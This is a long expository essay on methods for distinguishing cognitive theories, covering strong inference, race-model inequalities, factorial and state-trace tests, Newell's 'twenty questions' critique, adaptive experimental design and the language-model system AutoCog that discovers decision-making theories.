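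A model with explicit steps can also predict well. Milena Rmus and colleagues used a language model to write psychological models as short programs, and these matched or exceeded Centaur and the best handwritten models. A reader can see exactly what such a program does. By Gamboa's argument, though, its success wouldn't show that people go through the same steps.

Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, recommend looking beyond the average score, because a model can fit well overall and still fail in the few conditions designed to separate two theories. They also recommend comparing versions of a model that differ in one respect, to find out which features it needs to reproduce an effect. If a network reproduces an effect only when it has access to earlier trials, that is some reason to think the effect in people depends on memory for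 those trials, although a different kind of network might produce it without that access.

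## When is a yes-or-no result enough?

Nineteenth-century chemists wanted to know whether the bonds around benzene's ring of six carbon atoms alternate between two kinds or are all alike. Replacing two of the ring's hydrogen atoms should give five different compounds if the bonds alternate and three if they are all alike. Chemists found three, which ruled out alternating bonds regardless of how many grams of each compound they produced. Platt (1964), in *Strong Inference*, used this example to show that an experiment can exclude a theory without measuring anything.

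The count was effective because nobody could adjust a ring with fixed alternating bonds to give only three compounds. In general, a yes-or-no result is enough to reject one theory in favour of another if the first forbids the result at every setting of its free parameters and the second allows it. The two theories must also share the auxiliary assumptions behind these predictions, or researchers must have tested those assumptions separately.

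If a theory forbids a result, the result has zero probability under that theory, and the likelihood ratio against the theory is unlimited. In practice, there is always some doubt about the assumptions behind the prohibition. Suppose there is a 1 in 50 chance that one of them is false, and that the result would then be equally likely under both theories. The ratio can't exceed 50 to 1, however clear the result is. A positive result in the crow study would have done far less to distinguish the rival mechanisms, because all of them allowed it.

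### Strong inference and the missing suspect

Platt, a biophysicist, thought that molecular biology was advancing so quickly because its researchers routinely looked for experiments like the benzene one. He called the method *strong inference*. Researchers write down several hypotheses and devise an experiment whose possible outcomes would each exclude at least one of them. They run it, divide the surviving hypotheses into more specific versions, and start again. For example, James Watson and Francis Crick proposed in 1953 that DNA has two strands, which left open whether the strands stay together or separate when a cell divides. Matthew Meselson and Franklin Stahl labelled DNA with a heavier isotope and showed that the strands separate.

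Platt recommended asking of every experiment, "what hypothesis does your experiment disprove?" Many of the experiments Meehl complained about would disprove only the null hypothesis.

Platt trusted exclusions of this kind more than numerical agreement. He accepted that a prediction correct to five decimal places excludes a great many alternatives, but thought one correct to one or two places might be no better than a rule of thumb. Even extreme precision can fail to distinguish two theories. For example, Niels Bohr's and Erwin Schrödinger's theories of the atom predict the same value for the Rydberg constant, which determines the wavelengths of light that hydrogen gives off.

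The obvious problem with strong inference is that the list of hypotheses may be incomplete. A detective who clears four of five suspects has found the culprit only if nobody else could have done it. O'Donohue and Buchanan (2001) argue in *The Weakness of Strong Inference* that scientists can never list all the alternatives. In 1872, for example, the chemist August Kekulé suggested that benzene's two kinds of bond constantly swap places, which would also leave only three compounds. So the count excluded fixed alternating bonds but didn't show that all the bonds were alike.

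O'Donohue and Buchanan also object that Platt never showed that successful sciences use strong inference more than other sciences do. In *Is strong inference really superior to simple inference?*, McDonald (1992) doubts that it is the better method. He reviews an experiment in which people who ran strong tests were much less likely to get near the truth than people who ran simple tests of a false hypothesis.

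These are good reasons to doubt that strong inference is the fastest way to the truth, but its experiments can still rule theories out. If DNA strands separate, every theory in which they stay together is wrong, including theories nobody has thought of yet. An incomplete list of theories therefore matters less when an experiment tests something that a whole class of theories shares. Psychologists have done this in research on how people respond to two signals at once.

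### A race between a light and a tone

Suppose people have to press a key as soon as they see a light or hear a tone. On average, they respond faster when both come together. The brain may be combining the two signals, but a *race model* also predicts the speed-up. In a race model, separate processes detect the light and the tone, and whichever finishes first triggers the response. Detection times vary from trial to trial, so having two processes gives two chances of a fast detection. In the same way, the lower of two dice averages about 2.5, compared with 3.5 for a single die.

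The rival account is *coactivation*, in which both signals contribute to a single build-up towards the response. It predicts a speed-up too.

In 1982 the psychologist Jeff Miller worked out how large the speed-up could be in a race. If F(t) is the share of trials on which people have responded by time t, then every race model of this kind must satisfy

F_both(t) ≤ F_light(t) + F_tone(t)

for every value of t. Suppose people respond within 200 ms on 5% of trials with only the light and on 10% of trials with only the tone. In 100 trials with both signals, the light process will finish by then about 5 times and the tone process about 10 times. A response within 200 ms requires at least one of them to have finished, so there can be at most 15 such responses, and that many only if the two never finish early on the same trial. If people respond in time on 20% of the trials, they can't be relying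 on a race.

The inequality doesn't depend on how fast the two processes are or how much their times vary. Gondan and Minakata (2015) explain in *Redundant signals effect* that the processes don't need to be independent either. People could concentrate on the light in some trials and on the tone in others, and the limit would still be 15.

Miller found more fast responses than a race allows. According to Fox, Glavan and Houpt (2014), in *Evaluation of Cognitive Processing in Redundant Audio-Visual Signals*, the excess was significant at three of the points he tested, all among the faster responses. Miller (1986), in *Timecourse of coactivation in bimodal divided attention*, then tested two people over about a month, with short delays between the signals. The race models failed again, most clearly when the light came 67 to 100 ms before the tone. Both people responded more slowly to lights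 than to tones, so giving the light a head start probably brought the two processes closer together.

Critics have mostly attacked the assumption of *context invariance*, which is that the light process has the same distribution of finishing times with or without a tone, and vice versa. Suppose the tone makes people more alert, so that the light process finishes within 200 ms on 10% of trials instead of 5%. The two processes could then produce early responses on up to 20% of trials, so a race could produce the result above. Townsend, Liu and colleagues (2020) argue in *Interactive Parallel Models* that a violation doesn't imply coactivation, because two processes can speed each other up and still make separate decisions.

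There is some evidence that context invariance fails. *The role of context in experiments and models of multisensory decision making* (Yue and Otto, 2020) reports that people responded faster, but detected signals less well, when an irrelevant signal in another sense came at the same time. People also did worse when they had to watch for signals in two senses instead of one, largely because switching between senses takes time. Switching could produce a false violation of Miller's inequality because it slows some responses to single signals, while a trial with both signals always includes the sense the person used last, so it requires no switch. Researchers can check for this by analysing only trials that follow another trial of the same kind.

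Even if the critics are right, a violation still shows that the two signals affect each other somewhere before the response. It rules out a race between two processes that don't affect each other, but it doesn't show where they interact. Defenders of race models can't simply drop context invariance, because if the processes can have any speeds at all when both signals are present, a race can fit any set of response times. It is better to test the assumption. Townsend and colleagues show that researchers can sometimes do this by giving people a second task in which they respond only when both signals are present.

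The violation is also less reliable than its fame suggests. Fox and colleagues repeated Miller's experiment and analysed the results of 92 students. They found a clear speed-up with two signals but, at best, marginal evidence of a violation across the group. Five students did significantly better than an independent race would predict, and 12 did significantly worse.

Finding no violation doesn't show that people rely on a race. If people guess and press the key within 200 ms on 3% of all trials, the guesses add about 3 percentage points to the left side of the inequality and 6 to the right, which can hide a real violation. Gondan and Minakata recommend including trials with no signal so researchers can measure the guesses and subtract them.

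### One at a time or all at once?

When people look for a letter in a display, or decide whether a digit was in a list they have just memorised, they may check the items one at a time (*serial* processing) or all at once (*parallel* processing). In 1966 the psychologist Saul Sternberg found that the time people take to search their memory rises in a straight line with the number of items, and concluded that they check the items one at a time. *Serial vs. Parallel Processing* (Townsend, 1990) explains why that conclusion doesn't follow from the straight line.

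Parallel processing can take longer when there are more items, though many people assume it would take the same time for any number. Someone who has to finish every item must wait for the slowest, and the slowest of many tends to be slower than the slowest of a few. If dice rolls stand for finishing times, the highest of one, two, three and four dice averages 3.5, 4.5, 5.0 and 5.2. Each extra die adds less than the one before, so the curve flattens. Sternberg's data followed a straight line, and he took this as evidence against parallel processing.

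The dice calculation assumes that people process each item as fast in a group as on its own. If they instead divide a fixed capacity among the items, parallel processing can also produce a straight line. Suppose one item takes 40 ms at full capacity. With four items processed in parallel, each gets a quarter of the capacity, so all four finish at 160 ms. Someone who checks four items in turn at 40 ms each also finishes at 160 ms. The two mechanisms give the same finishing time for any number of items. Townsend concludes that a rising line shows mainly that capacity is limited, whether or not people check items in turn.

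If checking takes time and people have to check every item in turn, eight items must take longer than two. A response time that stays flat as items are added can therefore be strong evidence for parallel processing, but one that rises is only weak evidence for serial processing.

Some researchers acknowledged the problem but preferred the serial account because it seemed simpler. Townsend doubted this because, with practice, people's response times in some searches can become nearly constant regardless of the number of items. He thought it simpler to suppose that a parallel process had gained capacity than that a serial process had become parallel. He also warned that when researchers say people search "as if" serially, others soon accept as fact that they do.

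A better approach is to look for a result that serial processing doesn't allow, for example by showing people displays in which every item is a target. Someone who checks one item at a time finds a target on the first check, so the number of targets shouldn't affect how fast they respond. In many parallel models, more targets mean more chances of a fast detection, so people should respond sooner. Townsend judged that experiments of this kind had mostly supported parallel processing by 1990.

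Measuring accuracy is another way to tell serial from parallel processing. Suppose people see five letters either all together for 200 ms or one after another for 40 ms each. Someone who processes letters one at a time has about 40 ms for each letter in both conditions, and should be about equally accurate. Someone who processes them together has 200 ms for each letter in the first condition but only 40 ms in the second, and should do better in the first. Townsend reports that the results favoured parallel processing here too. The comparison works only if showing letters one by one doesn't disrupt someone who would process them that way anyway.

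Townsend didn't expect a single answer for all tasks. People seem to manage simple patterns in parallel but may have to take complex ones in turn. (Allen Newell doubted that answering either-or questions like this one would ever add up to a theory of the mind.)

### Reading the sign of an interaction

Varying the number of items can also change how much capacity each item gets. A *factorial test* avoids this problem by keeping the number of processes fixed at two and changing how long each one takes. Townsend and Nozawa set out the general version in 1995.

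Suppose people detect a light and a tone, each of which can be strong or weak. Detecting a strong signal takes 200 ms and detecting a weak one takes 300 ms. The researcher measures the average response time for all four combinations and calculates the *interaction contrast*:

(both weak) − (only light weak) − (only tone weak) + (both strong)

The contrast measures whether weakening one signal costs more time or less when the other is already weak.

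| How the two processes work | Both strong | One weak | Both weak | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One after the other | 400 ms | 500 ms | 600 ms | 0 |
| Together, stopping at the first finish | 200 ms | 200 ms | 300 ms | +100 ms |
| Together, waiting for both | 200 ms | 300 ms | 300 ms | −100 ms |

When the processes run one after the other, each weak signal adds 100 ms, whether the other signal is strong or weak. If they run at the same time and the first to finish triggers the response, one weak signal causes no delay, because the process with the strong signal still finishes at 200 ms, so the response is delayed only when both signals are weak. If both processes have to finish before people can respond, one weak signal causes the whole delay and a second adds nothing.

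Real detection times vary from trial to trial, but the predicted signs of the contrast stay the same if the processes are independent. The signs also don't depend on the specific values of 200 and 300 ms, as long as weak signals take longer to detect. A directional prediction can separate the mechanisms here because they predict different directions. For instance, a negative contrast is strong evidence against serial processing.

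A contrast of zero is harder to interpret. Townsend notes that many studies found no interaction and that some may have had too little power to detect one. Researchers should also check that each signal's strength affects response time on its own, since otherwise the contrast will be zero for a reason unrelated to the mechanism.

Coactivation can also produce a positive contrast, so finding one doesn't prove that there is a race. Suppose the activation from two signals adds up, a response requires 600 units, and a strong signal supplies 3 units per millisecond and a weak one 2. People then respond after 100 ms when both signals are strong, 120 ms when one is weak and 150 ms when both are weak, which gives a contrast of +10 ms.

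The full set of response times can separate these two accounts. Gondan and Minakata describe a version of Miller's inequality for this design. In a race, the share of responses by time t with two strong signals, plus the share with two weak ones, can't exceed the sum of the shares in the two mixed conditions. In the coactivation example, by 110 ms people have responded on every trial with two strong signals but on no trial in the mixed conditions, which can't happen in a race. Townsend mentions more complicated networks of processes that can match some of the signs, though he considers them less likely.

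The factorial test needs an assumption called *selective influence*, which is that the strength of the light affects only how long it takes to detect the light, and likewise for the tone. Suppose people really process the signals together and wait for both, but strain so hard to see a weak light that they also take 100 ms longer to detect the tone. The response times are then:

- 200 ms when both signals are strong
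- 300 ms when only the light is weak
- 300 ms when only the tone is weak
- 400 ms when both are weak, because the tone now takes 400 ms

The contrast is 400 − 300 − 300 + 200 = 0, so the parallel process gives the same result as a serial one. Gondan and Minakata point out that assuming selective influence amounts to assuming context invariance. A researcher who doubts Miller's inequality because a tone may change how people detect a light therefore has the same reason to doubt the factorial test.

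### Interactions that disappear on another scale

Many psychology experiments look for an interaction between two factors, and not all of them measure time. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, showed that an interaction in the scores may not reflect an interaction in the underlying process.

Suppose people learn some words well and others less well. They recall 87.5% of the well-learned words after 5 seconds and 75% after 20 seconds. Over the same interval, recall of the other words falls from 75% to 50%. This is a drop of 25 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for the well-learned words, so people seem to forget poorly learned words faster.

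But suppose forgetting reduces the strength of a memory, and each extra unit of strength halves the chance of failing to recall a word. One unit then gives 50% recall, two give 75% and three give 87.5%. The well-learned words have gone from three units to two and the others from two to one, so both have lost the same amount and the interaction has disappeared. Loftus drew four possible curves relating memory to recall. For the same data, two of the curves implied faster forgetting in one condition, the third implied equal rates, and the fourth implied slower forgetting.

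If researchers know only that recall rises with memory strength, they can trust only *crossover interactions*, in which the order of the conditions changes. For example, if people remember crammed words better after five minutes but spaced-out words better after a week, the crammed words can't be stronger in memory at both times, whatever the shape of the curve relating strength to recall. An interaction is *removable* if some rising curve could explain it without an interaction in memory strength. Researchers can trust a few more interactions if they know more about the curve. If recall levels off as memory gets stronger, for instance, a wider gap between two conditions at high levels of recall must reflect a wider gap in memory.

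An experiment with two factors at two levels each has three effects, one for each factor and one for their interaction. In *Buy three but get only two*, Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer (2014) extend Loftus's argument and conclude that the smallest of the three is always uninterpretable. In the forgetting example, the interaction is the smallest. The problem remained common enough that Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, surveyed the field 33 years after Loftus and worked through examples of the mistakes it can cause.

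Whether response times show an interaction can also depend on the scale. Suppose a harder task slows young people from 400 to 600 ms and older people from 600 to 900 ms. The older people slow by 100 ms more, but both groups take 50% longer. The extra 100 ms is an interaction that needs explaining if you think age adds a delay at a particular stage, but not if you think age slows everything in proportion.

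The factorial test also depends on the scale. If we convert the serial times of 400, 500 and 600 ms into speeds, they become 2.5, 2 and 1.67 responses per second, and the contrast is no longer zero. Using milliseconds is justified here because the theory is about durations, and the durations of successive processes add up. Theories of memory rarely provide a similar reason to measure strength in percentage points.

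### Plotting one measure against another

*State-trace analysis*, which the psychologist Donald Bamber introduced in 1979, does not require knowing the scale. The researcher tests people in several conditions on two measures, such as recall and recognition, and plots one measure against the other, with one point per condition. If both measures depend on a single hidden quantity, such as memory strength, and both rise with it, all the points must lie on one rising curve, which can have any shape.

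Suppose people recall 60% of the words and recognise 70% in one condition, and recall 50% and recognise 80% in another. Memory strength would have to be higher in the first condition to explain recall and higher in the second to explain recognition. This contradiction remains however strength is scaled, so the result excludes every theory in which both measures increase with a single memory strength. Psychologists have used this reasoning to ask whether two tasks depend on one mental system or two.

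The opposite result, in which the points lie on one curve, is much weaker evidence, because two hidden quantities may happen to rise and fall together in the conditions the researcher chose. Random error complicates both results, because a chance difference of a few percentage points can put two conditions in the wrong order.

The psychologist Gregory Ashby objected in 2014 that the plots can't show how many systems there are. A single system may have two quantities that vary separately, such as how much people remember and how willing they are to guess. Even a theory with one varying quantity can produce points that don't fit a rising curve. For example, beyond some point, more arousal might improve performance on an easy task but harm it on a hard one. To rule out a single cause, researchers therefore need independent evidence that both measures rise with it throughout the range they tested.

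## Why do yes-or-no experiments fail to add up, and how can they be designed better?

In the game Twenty Questions, one player thinks of an object and the others try to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. Allen Newell, who worked on both artificial intelligence and human problem-solving, thought psychologists were playing this game with nature and making no progress. In *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win* (Newell, 1973), his commentary on the papers from a symposium, he admired the experiments but couldn't see how they would ever add up to a theory of the mind.

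In a few minutes, Newell listed 59 phenomena that psychologists were studying, such as the moon illusion and people's good memory for the last items on a list. To explain them, psychologists mostly asked either-or questions. Newell listed 24 of these, including whether people search serially or in parallel, whether they learn gradually or all at once, and whether memories fade or interfere with each other. He wrote that "clarity is never achieved" on such questions, because researchers get tired of them or move on.

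Newell came across an example while preparing his comments. When people hear three items in the left ear and three others in the right at the same time, they find it easier to report one ear's items and then the other's than to report them pair by pair. The original explanation was that switching between ears takes time. In 1972, after some hundreds of papers on the subject, Wingfield and Byrnes proposed instead that memories decay, and that the order of reporting changes how long each item must be held in memory. Newell didn't judge whether they were right, but he was confident that their article wouldn't settle the issue.

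### How much is one answer worth?

Twenty yes-or-no answers can single out one hypothesis from 2²⁰, or about a million, if each answer is reliable and rules out half of the remaining hypotheses, so the number of questions isn't the problem. Each such answer provides one *bit* of information, the amount needed to decide between two equally likely possibilities.

Most experiments provide much less. In the distracting-tone example, an effect had a probability of 0.64 under one theory and almost 1 under the other. If the theories are equally likely beforehand, the researcher will find an effect 82% of the time. Finding one only changes the odds from 50–50 to 61–39, which removes about 0.035 bits of uncertainty. The other 18% of the time there is no effect, which almost rules out the second theory and removes nearly the whole bit. The average is 0.82 × 0.035 + 0.18 × 1, or about 0.2 bits.

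Twenty yes-or-no answers that provide 0.2 bits each give at most about 4 bits in total, enough to single out one hypothesis from about 16. With four times as many participants, a yes-or-no answer would provide only about 0.005 bits, because the experiment would nearly always find an effect whichever theory was true. Recording the slowdown in milliseconds would provide about 0.9 bits even with the original number of participants.

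### Why the answers don't combine

Newell's own explanation was mainly that people can do the same task in very different ways. He thought a psychologist can't predict a person's behaviour without knowing which method the person is using. To narrow down the possible methods, the psychologist needs to know the person's goal, the task, and the fixed limits of the person's mind.

He therefore told experimenters never to average over methods. David Klahr's paper at the symposium showed what can go wrong. Klahr measured how long people take to say how many dots they see when there are only a few. At one stage of the analysis, each extra dot seemed to take 66 ms. After Klahr separated out the trials with eye movements and looked at a single person, the figure was 25 ms. A theory that explained the 66 ms would have been a theory of a mixture. (Newell's standard example of this mistake was the smooth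 average curve of people who each learn suddenly.)

Theories also left out what Newell called the *control structure*, which determines the order in which the mind carries out its basic operations. A programming language, for example, needs rules about which operation comes next and under what conditions, as well as a list of operations such as adding and storing. Richard Atkinson and Richard Shiffrin described the memory stores in detail in their well-known model, but they had to invent a separate way of using the stores for each task. As long as theorists can do this, they can always explain an awkward result by proposing that people did the task another way.

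The either-or questions also made results harder to combine. Researchers cited a verdict such as "serial" from an earlier experiment without the details of the task, so nobody could tell whether two experiments with different verdicts really disagreed.

Newell suggested three remedies. One was to build complete models, including the control structure, that can carry out the experimental task. Another was to study a single complex task thoroughly. Donald Dansereau had done something like this with mental multiplication problems such as 17 × 638. His model had at least half a dozen parameters, such as the time to move a number into memory, and he measured them in separate small experiments instead of adjusting them to fit the multiplication times. The last was to write one program that could do many tasks, such as all the items on an intelligence test.

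### Can anyone win the game?

Herbert Simon, Newell's longtime collaborator, replied in 1980 with a chapter called *How to Win at Twenty Questions with Nature*, in a Routledge volume on speech. He thought some of the book's experiments, including work by Saul Sternberg and colleagues on how quickly people speak and type, showed a way to win.

In *What Is an "Explanation" of Behavior?*, Simon (1992) described the kind of law that makes experiments build on one another. He called a law "very weak" if it specifies only that y rises with x. A law with numbers is much stronger if researchers knew the numbers before the experiment, and it begins to explain the behaviour if they describe how the mind works.

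His example was how many words people can repeat back immediately. Earlier experiments had found that short-term memory keeps its contents for about 2,000 ms without rehearsal, that retrieving a familiar word takes about 300 ms, and that pronouncing it takes about 80 ms per syllable. If people can hold only what they can rehearse in time, the longest list has C words and S syllables, where

300C + 80S = 2,000

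A one-syllable word takes 380 ms, so people should manage about 5.3 of them. A three-syllable word takes 540 ms, so they should manage 3.7. Researchers can test both figures without adjusting any free parameters.

Newell had asked his audience to imagine where psychology would be in 1992, when he expected to retire. That year, Simon called it as progressive and cumulative as any science. But Simon agreed with much of Newell's diagnosis. He accepted that people use different strategies for the same puzzle, so a theory needs a program for each strategy and an account of when people use it.

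The psychologist Stephen Kosslyn gave a different reason for optimism in *You Can Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win* (2006). He argued that an either-or question can be productive if it is part of a theory of a larger system and has consequences at several levels, from the task the brain has to solve down to the brain areas involved.

Kosslyn's example was how people represent where things are. A *categorical* representation records that one hand is to the left of the other, however far apart they are, which helps people recognise a body in any posture. A *coordinate* representation records exact distances, which people need to walk around a table. The question built on an earlier distinction between a brain system that processes what an object is and another that processes where it is. It also led to the prediction that the left hemisphere would be better at categorical relations and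 the right at coordinate ones, and Kosslyn reports that they are.

The second question divides one of the answers to the first, so the two answers combine, as they do in the game. Most of the questions on Newell's list were not connected in this way. But this is one success, chosen by someone who had been writing about the distinction since the 1980s, so it shows that psychologists can sometimes ask questions whose answers combine, not that they usually do.

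### Running the experiment on simulated people

Both replies require theories specific enough to connect one experiment to another. To write a theory as a program that produces choices or response times, the theorist has to fill in the missing steps. Researchers can also use these programs to test an experiment before anyone takes part. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) is a beginner's guide to working with such models.

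Suppose two theories of forgetting agree that people recall every word immediately after studying it. In the power model, the chance of recall after t seconds is 1/√(t + 1). In the exponential model, it halves every 3 seconds. The last row of the table shows how much information one word provides, on average, if the models are equally likely beforehand.

| Delay before the test | 1 s | 3 s | 8 s | 15 s | 24 s | 99 s |
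|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, power model | 71% | 50% | 33% | 25% | 20% | 10% |
| Recall, exponential model | 79% | 50% | 16% | 3% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Information per word, in bits | 0.01 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Both models predict forgetting, so testing whether people forget does not help choose between them. Measuring recall very precisely after 3 seconds does not help either.

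In a *model recovery* test, researchers simulate people from each model and check whether their planned analysis identifies the model that produced the data. If every simulated person tries to recall 20 words after 3 seconds, the analysis does no better than chance, identifying the right model half the time. If they try after 24 seconds instead, it identifies the right model for 93% of the people simulated from the power model and 99.7% of those simulated from the exponential model.

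Real models have free parameters, so researchers simulate people with many parameter values and fit every model to every simulated person. *Estimation-uncertainty affects decisions with and without learning opportunities*, a study of how people choose when they are unsure of the odds, used 200 simulated people for each model. The results go into a *confusion matrix*, a table that shows, for data generated by each model, how often each fitted model is selected as the best. If recovery is perfect, the model that generated the data is always selected.

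With this check, researchers would have known not to use average learning curves to decide between gradual and sudden learning. But it covers only the models on the list. If people forget in some third way, the analysis will still pick one of the two, and even a perfect confusion matrix won't show the error.

### Choosing the conditions that separate the models

In the forgetting example, a delay of about 24 seconds is best only because we assumed we knew how fast people forget. If someone recalls 20% of the words after 24 seconds, the exponential model can also match this result if the chance of recall halves about every 10 seconds. It would then predict 82% recall after 3 seconds, whereas the power model predicts 50%. So the researcher needs to test at least two delays, and the 3-second test, though useless by itself, becomes useful alongside the 24-second test.

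The best delays also vary from person to person. The most informative delay is about 12 seconds instead of 24 for someone who forgets faster, if their chance of recall after t seconds is 1/(t + 1) under the power model and both models predict the same score at 3 seconds.

*Adaptive design optimisation* deals with this by choosing conditions during the experiment. A computer starts with a probability for each model and for each possible value of its parameters. It calculates how much information each available condition would provide on average, and the researcher runs the most informative one. The computer then uses the result to update the probabilities and chooses the next condition. Cavagnaro and colleagues demonstrated the method with the power and exponential models, and *Toward a New Application of Real-Time Electrophysiology* reproduces their simulation before applying the idea to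 recordings of brain activity.

The same method can estimate a model's parameters for each person when the model isn't in dispute. *Rapid, precise, and reliable measurement of delay discounting* uses it to measure how much people prefer money now to money later. The best conditions for estimating parameters may be poor ones for comparing models.

A computer can sometimes choose better experimental conditions than experts can. *Computational optimization of associative learning experiments* describes a 2018 study in which Balietti and colleagues asked experts in economics and behavioural science to set two features of an economic game so that rival models would disagree as much as possible. The experts' design cost more than the computer's and was less informative, both in simulations and with real players. But a computer can't always improve much on a design chosen by hand. If the data are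 very noisy, every design does badly, and if there are only a few models and little noise, the hand-chosen design may already be nearly perfect.

The calculation also depends on the probabilities the researcher starts with. *Knowing what to know* found that even when these were misleading, adaptive designs estimated parameters better than other sequential methods. Choosing between models carries another risk, because the computer selects conditions where the listed models disagree and may never test one where they all fail. It therefore makes sense to choose some conditions at random, and to test the winning model on conditions that were not used to select it.

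### Mapping many experiments at once

Fifty years after Newell's paper, *Beyond playing 20 questions with nature* (Almaatouq, Griffiths and colleagues, 2024) argued that little had changed. Its main example was whether groups perform better than the same number of people working alone. After a century of experiments, some studies find that they do, because members share information and correct one another's mistakes. Others find that they don't, because members slack off or argue. The experiments differ in the task, the size of the group, the rewards and much else, and researchers chose most of these features without recording why. So nobody can tell whether the results contradict each other or apply to different situations.

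Almaatouq and colleagues propose *integrative experiment design*. Researchers first list every feature that might matter, perhaps 50 or so for group performance. Each possible experiment is then a point in a *design space* with one dimension per feature. Researchers run experiments from many parts of this space and build a model that predicts the results of experiments nobody has run. They test those predictions, update the model and repeat the process.

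The number of possible experiments doubles with each yes-or-no feature. Eight features give 256, which a group of laboratories could run in full. Twenty give about a million, which is also how many alternatives twenty perfect yes-or-no answers could distinguish, and thirty give over a billion. With that many, researchers have to run a sample, chosen at random or by methods like adaptive design optimisation.

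Baribault and colleagues did something similar in 2018 with an experiment on subliminal cues. The original study had found that a cue telling people to favour speed or accuracy affected their responses even when another image hid the cue from awareness. Baribault and colleagues randomly varied 16 features of the experiment, such as the colour of the cue, across nearly 5,000 very small experiments. The cue had an effect only under conditions where people could consciously see it. Repeating the original experiment exactly could not have shown this, however many people took part.

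Research on gambling choices shows that an either-or question can have no single answer. Psychologists have long held that people dislike losses more than they like equal gains, and that they give too much weight to small probabilities. In the choices Peterson and colleagues used to train their neural network, neither tendency was equally strong throughout. The model that predicted best let the strength of both change smoothly, depending partly on how variable the outcomes were.

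This criticism may seem unfair to ordinary experiments, and Almaatouq and colleagues accept that a single experiment can be enough to show that something exists. For example, experimenters showed that employers were less likely to interview applicants with typically Black names. They also argue that *meta-analysis*, a statistical summary of many studies, comes too late to make studies comparable, although reviewers can already use it to combine results. Critics of a recent meta-analysis of more than 400 studies of attempts to "nudge" people's choices complained that the studies were too different to combine.

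The objection that the list of features may be incomplete is harder to answer. If the list leaves out an important one, two experiments at the same point in the space can give different results. Almaatouq and colleagues expect researchers to add features as they go. They think that if accurate predictions remain impossible, it is better to find that out than to keep believing in general laws.

Predicting results across the space may also fail to identify a mechanism, because the model that makes the predictions can be a neural network with no account of mental processes, which is the same limitation Centaur has. A map of where an effect occurs helps because it gives rival theories many more results to explain, but researchers still have to develop those theories.

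### AutoCog

Two groups have now built AI systems that supply theories as well as run experiments. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoCog, in which several copies of a language model do different parts of a psychologist's job. AutoCog always has two competing theories, each with a description in words and a program that makes choices. In each cycle, it designs an experiment for which the two theories predict different choices, checks this by simulation, and collects people's choices online. It then diagnoses where the weaker theory failed and revises or replaces it. A new theory must also account for the data from every earlier cycle, which addresses, at least within one task, Newell's complaint that results never add up.

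The task was to choose between two products that several experts had rated. People knew how reliable each expert was. There are three standard theories about how people do this:

- *Take-the-best*: they go by the most reliable expert whose ratings of the two products differ.
- *Tallying*: they count the favourable ratings.
- *Weighted adding*: they add up the ratings, giving more weight to more reliable experts.

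Jagadish and colleagues began with a recovery test. They generated choices from one of these strategies, started AutoCog with the other two, and ran it for five cycles. They measured error as the squared difference between the predicted and true proportions of people choosing each product, averaged over all the pairs. The starting theories had an average error of 0.066. The better of AutoCog's two final theories had an average error of 0.0025, which was statistically indistinguishable from the true strategy's error.

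They then replaced some of the choices with coin tosses. AutoCog's error was 0.011 with half replaced and 0.029 with three-quarters replaced. Another language model rated how similar the final theories' mechanisms were to the true one, from 0 to 1. The average rating was 0.70 without noise, 0.60 with half the choices replaced and 0.53 with three-quarters replaced. Even without noise, AutoCog was better at reproducing the choices than at finding the process behind them.

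Language models are trained on text about the standard theories, so recovering those theories might show only memorization. Jagadish and colleagues therefore also tried six odd strategies. AutoCog recovered four of these within five cycles, including one that alternated between the two options. It needed more cycles, up to 20, to match the other two, which were relying on a single expert and going against the majority.

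AutoCog ran two experiments per cycle on real people, with 25 participants in each, for a total of 250 people over five cycles. Each expert could only approve or disapprove of a product. The error of the best theory fell from 0.093 after the first cycle to 0.0097 after the last, so a typical prediction went from about 30 percentage points off to about 10. The winning theory also had a lower error than all three standard theories on data from an older study that AutoCog hadn't used (0.038, against 0.054 for weighted adding, the best of the three).

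In this theory, people add up the experts' ratings, weighting each by the expert's reliability raised to a power that differs from person to person. If the power is 0, all the weights are equal and the person is tallying. If it is 1, the person is doing ordinary weighted adding. If it is 10, experts with reliabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 get weights of 0.35, 0.11, 0.03 and 0.01. The first expert then outweighs the other three combined, and the person chooses exactly as take-the-best predicts.

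So the question of which strategy people use becomes a question about the size of one number. But this doesn't show that people who seem to use take-the-best are really adding. Both processes lead to the same choices, as with the two students in the earlier example, and AutoCog recorded only choices.

### A preregistered test

In a second run of the same size, experts could give ratings on a scale, and AutoCog ended up with two equally accurate theories. In the *diminishing returns* theory, an extra point matters less when the rating is already high. In the *threshold* theory, people treat each rating as either good enough or not, and add up the results. Both had an error of 0.018, compared with 0.138 for the starting theories. Jagadish and colleagues chose diminishing returns because the threshold theory predicted close to 50–50 for more than half of the pairs.

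They then tested it on new people, after publicly registering their predictions and analysis. On pairs where diminishing returns and a standard theory predicted opposite choices, people more often made the choice that diminishing returns predicted, by 26 to 36 percentage points depending on the standard theory. When one product led 1 to 0 on one rating and the other led 5 to 4 on another, people chose the first product 58% of the time.

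The last prediction was that a difference between products would matter less if all their ratings went up by the same amount. People chose the expected product 77.4% of the time with low ratings and 74.5% with high ones. The drop is in the predicted direction, but the evidence is weak because the 95% confidence interval for the difference, −0.3 to 6.1 percentage points, includes zero.

The results are good evidence against the three standard theories, none of which allows for diminishing returns. But their direction wasn't very surprising, because diminishing sensitivity is already central to prospect theory, the best-known account of how people choose between gambles. The registered comparisons also left out the threshold theory, the one rival that had done equally well. The threshold theory can also explain why people favour the low-range advantage. If a person's threshold is 1, a rating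 of 1 passes and 0 fails, but 4 and 5 both pass.

The trials with raised ratings could separate thresholds from diminishing returns. In one example, two products were rated 2, 0, 1, 1 and 0, 2, 1, 1. In the raised version, every rating was 3 points higher, giving 5, 3, 4, 4 and 3, 5, 4, 4. Someone with a threshold of 1 or 2 has a reason to prefer one product only in the first pair, because every rating in the second pair passes. Someone with a threshold of 4 or 5 has a reason only in the second pair, and someone with a threshold of 3 has none in either. Under diminishing returns, the same person should have a preference in both. The analysis could therefore check whether the people who preferred the first product in one version also preferred it in the other.

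AutoCog's search is also limited to the kinds of experiment and model that the researchers allow, and the system does not check that a program implements the verbal theory paired with it.

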